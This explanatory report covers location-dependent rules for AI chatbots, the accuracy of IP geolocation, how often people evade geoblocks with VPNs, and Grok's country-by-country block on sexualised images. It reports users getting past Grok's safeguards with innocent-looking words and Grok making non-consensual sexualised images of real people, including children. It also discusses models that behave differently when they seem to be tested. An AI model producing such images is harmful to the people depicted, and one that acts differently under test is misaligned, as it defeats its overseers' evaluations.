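# Location-dependent rules for AI models: whether they can be enforced and what they do to safety testing

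## Where a location rule can sit and how a service guesses location

A location-dependent rule makes an AI model's availability or answers depend on where the user is or appears to be. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and most people use them through online services run by companies. These services are not available everywhere. OpenAI keeps a list of supported countries, and using an account from anywhere else can get it blocked or suspended, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. This is a geoblock, a refusal of service or of a feature based on the user's apparent location. Video streaming services also use geoblocks, since a company may hold the right to show a film in one country but not in another. Other rules leave the service open and change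 only what it will produce. The chatbot Grok, for example, blocks some sexualised images depending on the user's country.

Location-dependent rules raise two questions. The first is how well they hold against people who try to get round them, for instance with a virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through another computer so that the user appears to be where that computer is. The second is whether they make safety tests less reliable. Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave in public use. How well the tests predict that behaviour is called their evaluation validity. A model that has learned to act differently depending on where it seems to be might also act differently when it seems to be in a test, which would make the tests less predictive. Nobody appears to have tested this directly with location, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

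A rule that depends on location needs something to work out where the user is. This can be the serving layer, which is the software the provider runs around the model and can change without retraining it. The model can then be the same in every country, so a test of it applies to users everywhere. Alternatively, the model can work out the location itself, by picking up clues about its surroundings and acting on them. People who test models have reason to worry about training a model to do this.

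### Four places for a rule

The outermost place for a location rule is an account or network check, which runs before any text reaches the model. The provider looks up the user's internet address, and perhaps a phone number or payment card, then accepts or refuses the request. Only the provider can change or remove this check, and it can do so without changing the model. The check is part of the service, so a copy of the model on someone else's computer doesn't include it. Users can still get around the check, for example through a relay, which is a server that holds accounts with the provider and passes on other people's requests. The provider then checks the relay's details instead of the user's.

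A rule can also sit one step further in, in a filter on inputs and outputs. The filter is usually a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks the user's message or the draft reply and blocks whatever breaks a rule. A provider can load different rules for different countries, which allows much finer distinctions than an account check. For example, the filter can block one kind of image in one country without affecting the rest of the service. But it relies on the same guess about location, and it also sometimes misjudges content. The provider again controls the filter, which is not part of the model and so is not included when the model is run elsewhere.

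The system prompt is a block of instructions that comes before the user's message and is usually hidden from the user. It may state the user's country. *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, used the line "You are a helpful assistant for a user in" followed by a place name. The serving layer supplies the country, and the model decides what to do about it. The provider can rewrite the prompt in minutes, and a business that builds a product on the provider's model can do the same with the part it writes. Ordinary users cannot delete the instruction, but they can contradict it. If a user writes that they are only visiting the country, the model's training determines whether it follows the system prompt or the user's message. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model writes a new prompt and can leave the rule out.

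The last place a rule can sit is the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Developers put a rule there by training, often by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. If the examples show one behaviour when the input has a certain feature and another when it doesn't, that feature can become a contextual trigger, something in the input that switches the trained behaviour on or off. The trigger could be a country name, a language or a mention of rupees. Changing such a rule requires training the model again. The provider can do that, and so can anyone else who has the weights, which many developers publish for download, although further training may only partly remove the behaviour. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a restriction in the serving software, which binds only the provider's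 own service, from one in the weights, which goes along with every copy, fine-tuned version and deployment. The paper adds that its own experiments on refusals could not separate the layers. An outsider who gets a refusal can't tell where it came from either, since any of the four places could have produced it.

A downloaded model has no address lookup attached, so a rule in its weights about users in a given country works only if the person running the copy states the country or the model infers it from the conversation. Inferring the country resembles evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to suspect, that someone is testing it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) explains that benchmarks can mislead if a model adjusts its reasoning or answers in response to cues that it is being evaluated. An artificial-sounding task may suggest a test and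 a local currency may suggest a country, but in both cases the model infers its circumstances from text and acts on the inference. Whether practice at one makes a model more inclined to do the other is an open question.

### What each signal measures

"Where the user is" can mean physical presence, residence or nationality, which often differ. Suppose a Brazilian citizen who lives in Lisbon is in Shanghai for a week of meetings. Her internet address on the hotel's Wi-Fi points to China, her bank card and phone number are Portuguese, and her passport is Brazilian. A rule against people in China applies to her, but a rule against residents of China does not. If a service checks the wrong signal for either rule, it will misclassify her even though every signal is accurate.

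APNIC's *Where are you?* (2025), the Asia-Pacific internet address registry's account of an expert workshop on the subject, also distinguishes between the locations of the user, the device and the point where traffic enters the public internet (the exit point). Remote-access software can put the user far from the device. A VPN puts the device far from the exit point, so to an outside observer it looks like any other machine there.

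Services rely most on the internet address to guess a user's location. Unlike a phone number with a country prefix, an internet address contains no location, so services have to look it up in a database. Firms such as MaxMind compile these databases from registry records of which organisation holds each block of addresses, from files called geofeeds in which network operators declare where they use their addresses, and from timing measurements. Firms differ in what they try to locate. APNIC reports that MaxMind tries to locate the person using the device, whereas Akamai, which delivers web content, tries to locate the network gateway and so gives a VPN's exit point as the location. Satellite connections add further ambiguity because many Starlink customers in France reach the internet through Germany, Italy or the UK, and the locations Starlink declares seem mostly to follow the customer's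 contract.

A payment card reveals the country of the bank that issued it, which is usually where the holder lived when opening the account. OpenAI blocks users who pay with a method from outside its supported countries. A service can't check users on a free plan this way because they don't provide a card.

A phone number indicates the country of the operator that issued it. Under Anthropic's *Verify your phone number*, a new user must receive a text message on a number from a supported location, and internet-based numbers do not count because they are easy to get from abroad. Anthropic also requires the user to be physically in a supported location, but the text message does not verify this. It shows that somebody can read messages sent to that number, and up to three accounts can share one number.

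Identity documents are weaker evidence of location than they seem. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for an original passport, driver's licence or national identity card, and accepts documents from most countries. A passport shows the holder's nationality, and a driver's licence suggests where they lived when it was issued, but neither shows where they are when they use the service.

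The device's own positioning is the only one of these signals that measures physical location directly. A phone with a clear view of the sky can locate itself to within about five metres. But a website or app needs the user's permission to read that position, and the phone's owner can fake it. APNIC puts downloads of apps that fake a GPS position in the tens of millions. Time zone and language settings are even easier to change.

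The last signal is what people write. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) uses the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An open-weight model, Llama 3.3, guessed each user's country from their messages, excluding those in which users explicitly described themselves. Its weighted F1 score, which penalises both wrong guesses and missed users, was 0.86 out of 1, and the first 5% of a history contained most of the signal. So a model can often infer a user's country without an address lookup. The errors were very uneven, though. The model misidentified about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis, often as American or British, partly because it took fluent English as a sign that a user was American. A location rule based on such guesses would therefore go wrong mostly for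 particular groups of people.

Providers combine signals to guess a user's location. Anthropic infers a user's country or region from their internet address "and other signals", and users cannot switch this off, according to Anthropic's *Does Claude use my location?* The company does not name the other signals.

### How accurate the internet address is

An IP address usually identifies an ordinary user's country correctly. In *Geolocation accuracy*, MaxMind estimates that its products identify a user's country with 99.8% accuracy, but cities in the United States with only 66%. This is the vendor's own estimate, but independent work roughly agrees on countries. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton and colleagues, 2026) checked four databases, including MaxMind's free one, against 37,302 observations with known positions in 175 countries. Each database gave the wrong country in fewer than 1%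 of cases. The databases were much less accurate about exact position, with a median error of 3 to 16 kilometres on fixed networks and 179 to 207 kilometres on mobile ones, but most of that error stayed within national borders. Some errors were clustered. For example, two of the databases placed 167 satellite observations from Fiji in the United States.

These figures describe people who are not hiding their location. Nabi and colleagues dropped any address that appeared in more than one place, to remove shared and VPN addresses. MaxMind acknowledges that it may locate a VPN's server but cannot locate the person using it.

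Results for servers are much worse. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Leung and Gasser (2026) evaluated six databases on public test servers maintained by network operators. The databases placed between 52% and 96% of the servers in the right country. Both researchers work for IPinfo, whose database did best and whose measurement network they used to check the servers' true locations. The ranking therefore deserves some caution, though the gap between databases is still strikingly wide. VPN exits and relays also tend to run on servers in data centres, so these figures may be more relevant for people trying to get round a rule.

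VPN companies' claims about location are often false. *Should You Trust Your VPN Location?*, an IPinfo investigation by Dowling, Martins and Donnini with results updated in April 2026, tested about 150,000 exit addresses from 20 VPNs. For 17 of the 20, some traffic left from a different country than the one advertised, and 38 countries on the VPNs' lists never appeared as a real exit. The method uses response times to limit how far away a server can be, since a signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. NordVPN's "Bahamas" server answered a probe in Miami in 0.27 milliseconds, there and back, so it was at most 27 kilometres from the probe. VPN companies call this a virtual location. The company declares the address as Bahamian, and databases that rely on declarations repeat that claim.

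IPinfo sells a competing database built on measurement, so it has an interest in this result, but academic researchers have found much the same. In *Not All Roads Lead to Rome*, Singh, Ricci and Gamero-Garrido (2026) excluded 48 of 221 VPN exit addresses, about 22%, because they could not confirm the advertised country. Their test was deliberately strict, so some of the 48 may have been in the advertised country after all. In 2018, a team at Carnegie Mellon University estimated the positions of 2,269 proxy servers and found that a third were definitely outside the advertised country and that the location of another third was doubtful.

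None of this does much to stop people from evading a geoblock, because the block depends on where a database lists their address. A VPN user whose exit address is listed as Canadian can get into a service open to Canada even if the server is in Chicago. The false locations matter more to anyone who uses a VPN to find out how a model behaves abroad. A tester who picks "Somalia" from NordVPN's menu may be sending traffic through a server in Nice, and the service may then apply its Somali rules or its French ones, depending on which database it uses.

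### False passes and false blocks

A location check can admit someone the rule was meant to keep out (a false pass) or refuse someone the rule doesn't cover (a false block). Even a check with fairly low error rates can produce many false blocks, because the people the rule is meant to keep out are usually a small minority.

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 users, 2% of them in a blocked country. Its location check catches 90% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

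| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the blocked country | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Elsewhere | 9,800 | 970,200 | 980,000 |
| All users | 27,800 | 972,200 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 27,800 people refused, 9,800 (about 35%) are refused by mistake. The share is this high because the 1% error rate applies to a group 49 times the size of the one the check is meant to block. If only 0.2% of users were in the blocked country and the error rates stayed the same, about 85% of refusals would be mistakes. In the original case, cutting the rate of wrongful flags from 1% to 0.2% would lower the share of mistaken refusals to about 10%.

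Location checks sometimes block people wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that people can see an unsupported-country error at home after using their device in an unsupported region, and it advises them to clear their browser's cache and cookies or try another browser. That advice suggests that data left over from the trip causes the error. A block during the trip itself is correct if the rule applies to where people are, but wrong if it applies to where they live.

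The 2,000 false passes are unlikely to be a random tenth of the people in the blocked country. They will include most of those who tried hardest to get in, and if the rule is meant to keep out determined users, those may be the ones who matter. A provider can block more of them by refusing all traffic from known VPN addresses, but this also causes more false blocks among people elsewhere who use a VPN for work or privacy. How far a provider will go depends partly on money. APNIC points out that a person may care a good deal about hiding their location, while the provider, for whom they are one customer among millions, has little reason to spend as much on finding it. Large fines for breaking a location rule give the provider more reason to spend.

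## How many people get round location blocks on the web

A VPN defeats most checks on internet addresses, so people can usually get round a geoblock. But a block that anyone could evade may still keep most people out if few bother to evade it. Governments restricted websites by location long before anyone restricted AI models that way, and researchers have measured how people responded. The best recent evidence comes from age checks on pornography in Britain and the United States, and from China's national firewall.

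### Age checks in Britain

On 25 July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act began to require many sites to keep children away from pornography with real age checks, such as estimating age from a photo of the user's face. The checks apply to people in the UK, so users can often avoid them by using a VPN to appear to be abroad. About 2.2 million people a day now use VPN apps on their phones, up from 1.2 million before the requirement took effect, according to the *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) by Ofcom, the UK regulator.

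In Ofcom's earlier estimate, by contrast, daily VPN use doubled to about 1.5 million and then fell to 900,000 by November 2025, which suggested a short burst of interest. Those figures came from the analytics firm Apptopia, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act*, while the new ones come from a competitor, Similarweb. Whether the rise lasted therefore depends on which firm's data is more accurate. Neither firm's figures cover laptops or show why people use a VPN. They also can't show how many people who already had a VPN started using it to avoid age checks.

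Sign-up and download figures are even harder to interpret. One VPN company reported that its hourly sign-ups rose by more than 1,400% on the day the checks began, according to TechRadar's *VPN demand skyrockets in the UK as age verification checks are enforced* (2025). The rise began at midnight, which is good evidence that the checks caused it. But the percentage could represent a few hundred people or a hundred thousand, depending on the usual number of sign-ups. It also doesn't show how many of the new customers were children, kept the VPN, or used it to visit a site with age checks.

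Ofcom estimates that daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Some of those visitors may still be using the sites, because the data don't include anyone who connected to a VPN before browsing. Others moved to sites without checks. Of 17 such sites that Ofcom followed, ten gained visitors, and one went from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to around 25,000.

Surveys give a better estimate of the share of people who evade restrictions. In March 2026, Ofcom found that a quarter of children aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. BMG Research's *Children’s circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey of 2,299 children in the same age range for the British government, found that 10% had at some point got past an age check by changing their apparent location. BMG asked about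 "settings or tools" in general and set no time limit, which may explain the higher figure. Both surveys may have missed children who didn't want to admit evading restrictions.

Children also got round the checks in other ways more often than by changing location. In BMG's survey, 24% of all children had got past a check by pretending to be someone else, most often by giving a false date of birth. More than half had deliberately picked a site or app because it had no check or an easy one.

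Some much higher figures describe narrower groups. Ofcom's *Proving age to access online pornography* (2026) reports that 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds who say they have viewed pornography online have used a VPN. BMG's figure for all children of that age is 31%. The headline of ISPreview's *Survey Warns a Third of UK Adults Use VPNs* (2026) is based on a finding that 29% of a group, apparently adults who did not want to verify their identity, had used a VPN to avoid the checks.

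### Blocked sites in American states

The American evidence is stronger because states introduced age-verification laws at different times, so researchers could compare states that had them with states that didn't. Since 2023, 25 states have passed such laws, which require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. In most of those states, Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking all visitors, including adults. Most Pornhub users in states with these laws therefore faced a location block, even though the laws concern age.

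In *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026) compared Google searches in states that had passed an age-verification law with a "synthetic control", a combination of states with no such law, used to estimate what searches would have been if the law hadn't passed. Three months after the laws passed, searches for the main complying site were down 51%, searches for a large site that ignored the laws were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. The laws evidently increased interest in VPNs, but a percentage rise in searches doesn't show how many people use them, and someone who searches once may use a VPN for years or never install it.

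In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) measured browsing directly, using a panel of about 555,000 phones and computers whose owners had agreed to install tracking software from the market research firm Comscore. Comscore assigns each device to its owner's home area regardless of its internet address, so if someone in Texas visits Pornhub through a server in another state, the visit still counts as one from Texas. The study compared devices in 15 states with devices in states where Pornhub had never blocked access or had not yet done so, from 16 weeks before each block to eight weeks after. Before the blocks, time spent on Pornhub had followed similar trends in both groups.

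One to two months after a block, time on Pornhub was down 54%. Brown and colleagues found that about half the time people had spent on the 25 largest adult sites was on sites that never complied with the laws. Of the time spent on complying sites, 59% continued there, which they attribute to VPNs, about 20% moved to non-complying sites and about 20% stopped.

The VPN explanation is an inference, since the panel doesn't record VPN use. Some of the remaining time could come from people looking at Pornhub's notice about the block, or from devices assigned to the wrong state because their media market crosses a border. Among devices in markets that lie mostly within one state, Brown and colleagues found that Pornhub time fell by about 60%, so wrongly assigned devices may account for a little of the apparent evasion. VPNs still seem the most likely explanation for most of it.

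The 59% is also a share of time. The share of people is unknown and could be much smaller, because the heaviest third of adult-site visitors in the panel accounted for about 95% of the time spent. If three in five of those heavy users evaded the blocks and nobody else did, the figure could still be 59%, even though only about a fifth of visitors had evaded them. Everyone in the panel is an adult, so the study doesn't cover the minors the laws were meant for. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 24, appeared to evade the blocks more than those aged 25 to 44.

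### China's firewall

China blocks many foreign services, including Google and WhatsApp, and punishes people for getting round the blocks. Estimates of how many of its internet users have a VPN used to range from 3% to 30%. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, an analysis for the online magazine ChinaFile, Batke and Edelson (2026) argue that the true figure is near the bottom of that range. Their evidence comes from leaked internal documents of Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that builds censorship and surveillance systems. Wu, in *Geedge & MESA Leak*, reports that the leak occurred on 11 September 2025 and contained more than 500 gigabytes.

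In 2022 and 2023, Geedge ran a field test in Xinjiang, the north-western region where many Uyghurs live. It monitored traffic on the networks of China's three biggest internet providers and wrote weekly reports. Batke and Edelson analysed the reports from January to July 2023 for two of the three, China Unicom and China Mobile. The reports cover only traffic that crossed the region's border and don't give the number of VPN users, so Batke and Edelson had to estimate a range.

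The paper's upper limit counts all traffic to and from foreign countries as VPN traffic, which gives an average of just over 4% of total traffic. The lower estimate is based on Google, which had more users than any other foreign service in the reports, with connections from about 48,000 internet addresses on an average day. Doubling this to allow for missing data and rounding up gives 100,000 people, or 0.4% of the region's population. The paper's best guess is that VPN users made up a low single-digit percentage of the population.

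Both ends of the range are uncertain. The upper figure is a share of traffic, and more than 4% of people could have been using a VPN, because someone who sends a few messages a day through one adds hardly any traffic. The lower figure may be too high, because Batke and Edelson suspect that most of the connections to Google failed. The average user exchanged only 1.7 megabytes with it, less than a single search needs. But the lower figure also leaves out people with unapproved VPNs, which would have hidden from Geedge which sites they visited. The users it does count were probably on VPNs that the state permits, mainly for business, and can monitor. Still, so little foreign traffic is hard to reconcile with anything like 30% of people using a VPN regularly.

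Xinjiang is also unusual because fear probably keeps VPN use lower there than elsewhere. The authorities have sent many people to detention camps and have punished some just for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson reply that the automated blocking worked largely the same way across China, and that even if use elsewhere were two or three times as high, it would probably still be in single digits. That is a reasonable guess, but they have no comparable data from other provinces. The advocacy group Human Rights in China accepted the broad finding and called circumvention "lower than many advocates hoped" (HRIC 2026).

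### Why the rates differ

The American 59% and the few percent in Xinjiang are not directly comparable, because the American figure is a share of the time that existing users spent on certain sites, while the Chinese figure is a share of a whole population. About two-thirds of devices in the American panel never visited an adult site. In the example above, where a fifth of visitors did all the evading, the evaders would make up only about 7% of devices.

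People in the two countries still face very different choices. American age-check laws put the duty on websites, and Brown and colleagues note that users who evade a block have little fear of punishment. In China, such users can be fined up to 15,000 yuan (roughly $2,000), according to *The Great Firewall Is Winning* (Zukas, 2026), a post on a VPN seller's blog. VPNs are also harder to get there. In Britain, by contrast, 36% of the children who use a VPN told BMG that it was free, and 64% of those who had changed their apparent location to pass an age check said it was easy.

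Habit also affects whether people get round a block. The American blocks interrupted something people had been doing the week before. China has blocked many foreign services for years, and domestic apps have taken their place. In the Xinjiang data, the five most popular domestic apps had 25 times as many users as the five most popular foreign ones. Someone who has always used a Chinese messaging app, and whose friends all use it, has little reason to get round a block on WhatsApp.

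But low use doesn't prove low demand. In late May and early June 2023, something briefly let WhatsApp traffic through on China Unicom, perhaps a new evasion tool or a technical change to the firewall. Within weeks, the number of WhatsApp users there grew by several orders of magnitude, although WhatsApp traffic peaked at about 0.1% of the total. The law and people's habits can't have changed much in that time, so easier access most likely caused the growth. The comparison between China and the United States can't isolate the effect of easier access, because the two countries also differ in cost, legal risk, habit and demand.

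### The debate on restricting VPNs

If ease of access matters this much, making VPNs harder to use should reduce evasion, and some politicians and officials want to do that. PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026) quotes Rachel de Souza, the Children's Commissioner for England, calling VPNs "absolutely a loophole that needs closing". Utah has tried to make adult sites potentially liable when minors use VPNs to get past age checks. The British government plans to bar under-16s from some social media in 2027, which will give more children a reason to appear to be abroad. The American data offer some support for restrictions, since about three times as many hours stayed on complying sites, apparently through VPNs, as moved to non-complying ones. A restriction could also put off casual users even if determined ones found another way.

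Jones (2026) replies in *Lawmakers Can't Ban VPNs No Matter How Hard They Try* that governments can make particular sites harder to reach, but that closing every workaround would take more identity checking, network surveillance and control over people's devices than most liberal democracies would accept. The founder of a VPN company told Jones that bans would push casual users from audited services to free ones that make money by selling user data. The founder has a commercial interest, but the worry is plausible. Restrictions would also affect many people who aren't evading anything. The most common reason British children gave BMG for using a VPN was to keep their activity private, and 43% of the children who used one said a parent paid for it.

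The Xinjiang data suggest that China's VPN ban works on most people. Another of Jones's interviewees says that even China struggles to enforce the ban, which may be true of determined users. A government can therefore greatly reduce evasion without blocking every route. But China has done so by inspecting traffic and frightening people, which supports Jones's point about what effective enforcement would require.

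Restricting VPNs might also achieve less than the American figures suggest. Half of the viewing time in the US was already on sites that ignored the laws, and people who lost their VPN could switch to those. Brown and colleagues discuss an alternative in which a phone verifies its owner's age during setup and passes the result to any adult site it visits. This works even with a VPN on, although sites that ignore the law could also ignore the signal. It suits age rules because a person's age is the same wherever their traffic seems to come from. A location rule would require the phone to report where it is, which its owner can fake.

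## Grok's country-by-country block on sexualised images

Pornhub blocked all visitors from some states, but a company can also keep a service open and switch off one feature in some countries. In January 2026, Elon Musk's social media platform X said it was doing this with Grok, a chatbot that had been producing huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. Grok's developer, then called xAI, has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI).

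People can use Grok in three ways. They can tag the @Grok account in a thread on X and get a public reply, write privately to a chatbot inside X, or use a separate app and website known as Standalone Grok. These distinctions come from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under Canada's privacy law. They matter because X's new rules didn't clearly cover all three.

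### From the first images to the block

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button sent users to Grok's website, which edited the pictures. Users also began asking the @Grok account to undress people in photos. The companies told the commissioner that some users got past the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "floss". *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January the account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards".

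The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner took no position on the total.

On 8 January, xAI stopped non-paying users from making images through the Grok account. X said this would help it hold abusers accountable. Lawmakers and victims called the step "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation*). Malaysia and Indonesia then became the first countries to block Grok, and the Philippines said it was preparing to do the same. These temporary blocks were much broader than a rule about one feature, because they kept people from using the chatbot for anything else. They also didn't stop people abroad from making images of Malaysians.

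X's main announcement, made late on 14 January, contained two rules, according to the Associated Press report *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026). The first barred all users everywhere, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit photos of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothes. The second was a geoblock on generating such images in places where they are illegal, which requires the company to decide what each country's law forbids.

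The geoblock probably had little to do with the sharpest measured fall in these images, which came before it. AI Forensics, another non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and found that over half showed people in minimal attire. By 13 and 14 January, the share in its sample was close to 10%. The changes xAI made on 8 January are a more likely cause. It limited the account's images to subscribers and, according to what it told the commissioner, stopped the account from answering requests for sexualised images of identifiable people. Neither change depended on the user's country.

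### What testers found

After the announcement, nine Reuters reporters tested Grok with a series of prompts. They were in the United States and Britain and uploaded fully clothed photos of themselves or colleagues, according to *Elon Musk's Grok Still Generates Nonconsensual Sexualized Images Despite X's Promised Curbs* (Gairola, 2026). Reuters found that the public @Grok account was no longer producing sexualised images at the same rate, but the chatbot still made them in private, even when reporters warned that the people in the photos did not consent (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 3 February 2026).

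Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts in the first round (82%) and 29 of 43 in a later one (67%), according to *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. With so few prompts, the drop could easily be chance. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests, so refusing them was feasible. Particle.news also reports that MediaNama, an Indian technology publication, saw Grok's X account still undressing women in users' photos. That would be a failure of the first rule, unless MediaNama saw this before the announcement.

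Standalone Grok was an obvious gap in the block. On the morning of 15 January, the Associated Press found that the editing tool was still available on the app and website. Free users could also reach it through the "Edit Image" button on X. A free account based in California could generate images of people in bikinis, although Kurtenbach doesn't give the number of prompts or say whether the people were real. The Guardian also found that the standalone version still produced sexualised images.

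None of this shows that the location check failed. The announced editing rule named only the Grok account, so it didn't obviously cover the app, the website or the "Edit Image" button, which appeared on X but led to the website. The California test is also weak evidence about the geoblock, because the block applies only where the images are illegal, and a picture of an adult in a bikini may well be legal in California.

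The British reporters came closer to testing the geoblock, but the timing makes their results hard to interpret. Sharing intimate images without consent was already illegal in Britain, but creating or requesting them became illegal only on 6 February (Ofcom, 2026), three days after Reuters published its results. If X applied the block only in countries that ban creating these images, it may not have blocked British users by then.

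A proper test of the location check would involve sending the same photo and prompt many times from a country where the block applies, from one where it doesn't, and through a VPN. No published test seems to have done this, so it is unknown how easily people can get round Grok's geoblock, though there is no obvious reason to expect it to resist VPNs better than other geoblocks do.

xAI told the Canadian commissioner that on 14 January it extended the account's safeguards to the private chatbot on X and to Standalone Grok, for all users. If that is right, the later images came from products whose safeguards didn't work well, rather than from products that had none. Neither explanation involves a mistake about anyone's location.

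The measures listed in the commissioner's findings don't include a geoblock. Perhaps the companies didn't count Canada as a place where the images were illegal. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* that the Canadian government was still trying in June 2026 to pass a bill to make non-consensual sexual deepfakes a crime. Yet the commissioner found that the images already broke privacy law. So a block that applies "where it's illegal" can cover different countries depending on which laws the company considers.

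There is little evidence about later months. In March, X told the commissioner that its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", but it did not give the starting number, and xAI gave no figures for Standalone Grok. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated images still on Grok's platform. Some could be old images that nobody had removed.

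### Whose location matters

Even a perfect location check would show only where the person making the request is, while the harm falls on the person in the picture, the law and policy site Just Security argues in *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*. Someone in a country without the block can make a fake image of a woman in Britain, and people in Britain can share it within minutes. Just Security concludes that X should apply its limits to users worldwide.

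Just Security concedes that a geoblock reduces the creation of these images within the country, but argues that this doesn't meaningfully limit the underlying risk. That seems too strong as a general claim, because the effect depends heavily on where the people making the images are. The proportional fall in images of a given person is roughly the share made by people in blocked countries, multiplied by the fraction of those that the block prevents.

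A geoblock could help private individuals much more than celebrities, because people who make fake images of someone they know probably often live in the same country as that person. If classmates and neighbours made 90% of the fake images of a schoolgirl in a blocked country, and the block prevented half of those, the total would fall by 45%. If people in blocked countries made only 10% of the fake images of a film star with admirers everywhere, the same block would cut the total by 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The block would help less if blocked users switched to another image tool.

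Another weakness is that the geoblock adds protection mainly where victims already have some. It stops users who live where the images are illegal, and the police there can already act against those users. Users elsewhere face no block and perhaps no law against the images.

The best argument for a geoblock over a worldwide ban is that it still allows lawful uses. Someone may want to see how they look in a swimsuit before buying it, and the commissioner noted that Grok's terms don't seem to forbid sexualised images made with the subject's consent. But the companies don't check for consent, and the commissioner accepted that doing so might be impractical on a service like X. Without that check, leaving the feature on for lawful users also leaves it on for people who want to humiliate someone, and that harm outweighs a fairly minor convenience.

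X had already adopted a worldwide rule for the @Grok account, which Just Security omits when it describes the company's response as geoblocking. Users can't evade a worldwide rule with a VPN, but enforcing it still requires a filter that recognises forbidden requests, and the Reuters tests suggest that Grok's filters often missed them.

Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the court ordered xAI to stop Grok from making sexualised images of Asato, the rule would depend on who is depicted, so xAI could comply fully only by refusing such requests from every country.

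### What regulators have decided

No regulator has accepted the geoblock as enough, although the two largest investigations have yet to reach a decision. Britain's Ofcom came closest to approval. On 15 January, three days after opening an investigation into X, Ofcom (2026) called X's changes "a welcome development" but said the investigation would continue. It was referring to the measures on the Grok account and didn't mention the geoblock.

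British law also requires X to protect people in the UK from seeing illegal content, and a block on creating images there doesn't stop images made abroad from appearing on their screens. X could add a second geoblock that hides those images from British users only, since the law doesn't require platforms to limit what people in other countries see. A British victim's picture could still circulate everywhere else.

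Ofcom has the least power over Standalone Grok, the product that journalists most clearly found still unblocked. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there, because the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. For pornographic images, the Act requires only age checks. Britain's privacy regulator opened a separate investigation into both X and xAI.

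Ofcom planned to run its own tests of X and of Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October it narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional finding against X, and it promised another update before the end of the year, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026).

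The European Commission opened an investigation on 26 January into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform in the EU (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said at the time that the risks "seem to have materialised" (Law Society of Ireland, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok as a possible risk. The case still had no outcome in early December, the same week that an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. A company might respond by removing the feature only in the EU, which would create another geoblock.

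Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, went further. On 11 June, he found that X and xAI had broken privacy law by making sexualised images of people without their consent. Under that standard, the user's location doesn't matter. He recommended suspending Grok's image tool on all the companies' products until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies agreed to annual independent audits but refused to suspend the tool, and Dufresne told reporters that he couldn't force them to.

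In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that X's January statements about preventing such edits were misleading because people could still make the images on the standalone app and website, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). SpaceXSI replied that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". That reply doesn't address Virginia's complaint about the standalone app and website, where users may not have needed new tactics.

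## Keeping users in China off Claude

Anthropic's ban on using Claude from China is much better documented than Grok's geoblock. Anthropic has tightened the ban repeatedly since 2025. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models in mainland China or Hong Kong, according to Fortune (2026). People in China can generally still reach ChatGPT through a VPN, but Anthropic is more aggressive about closing accounts it suspects people in China control, according to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* (2026).

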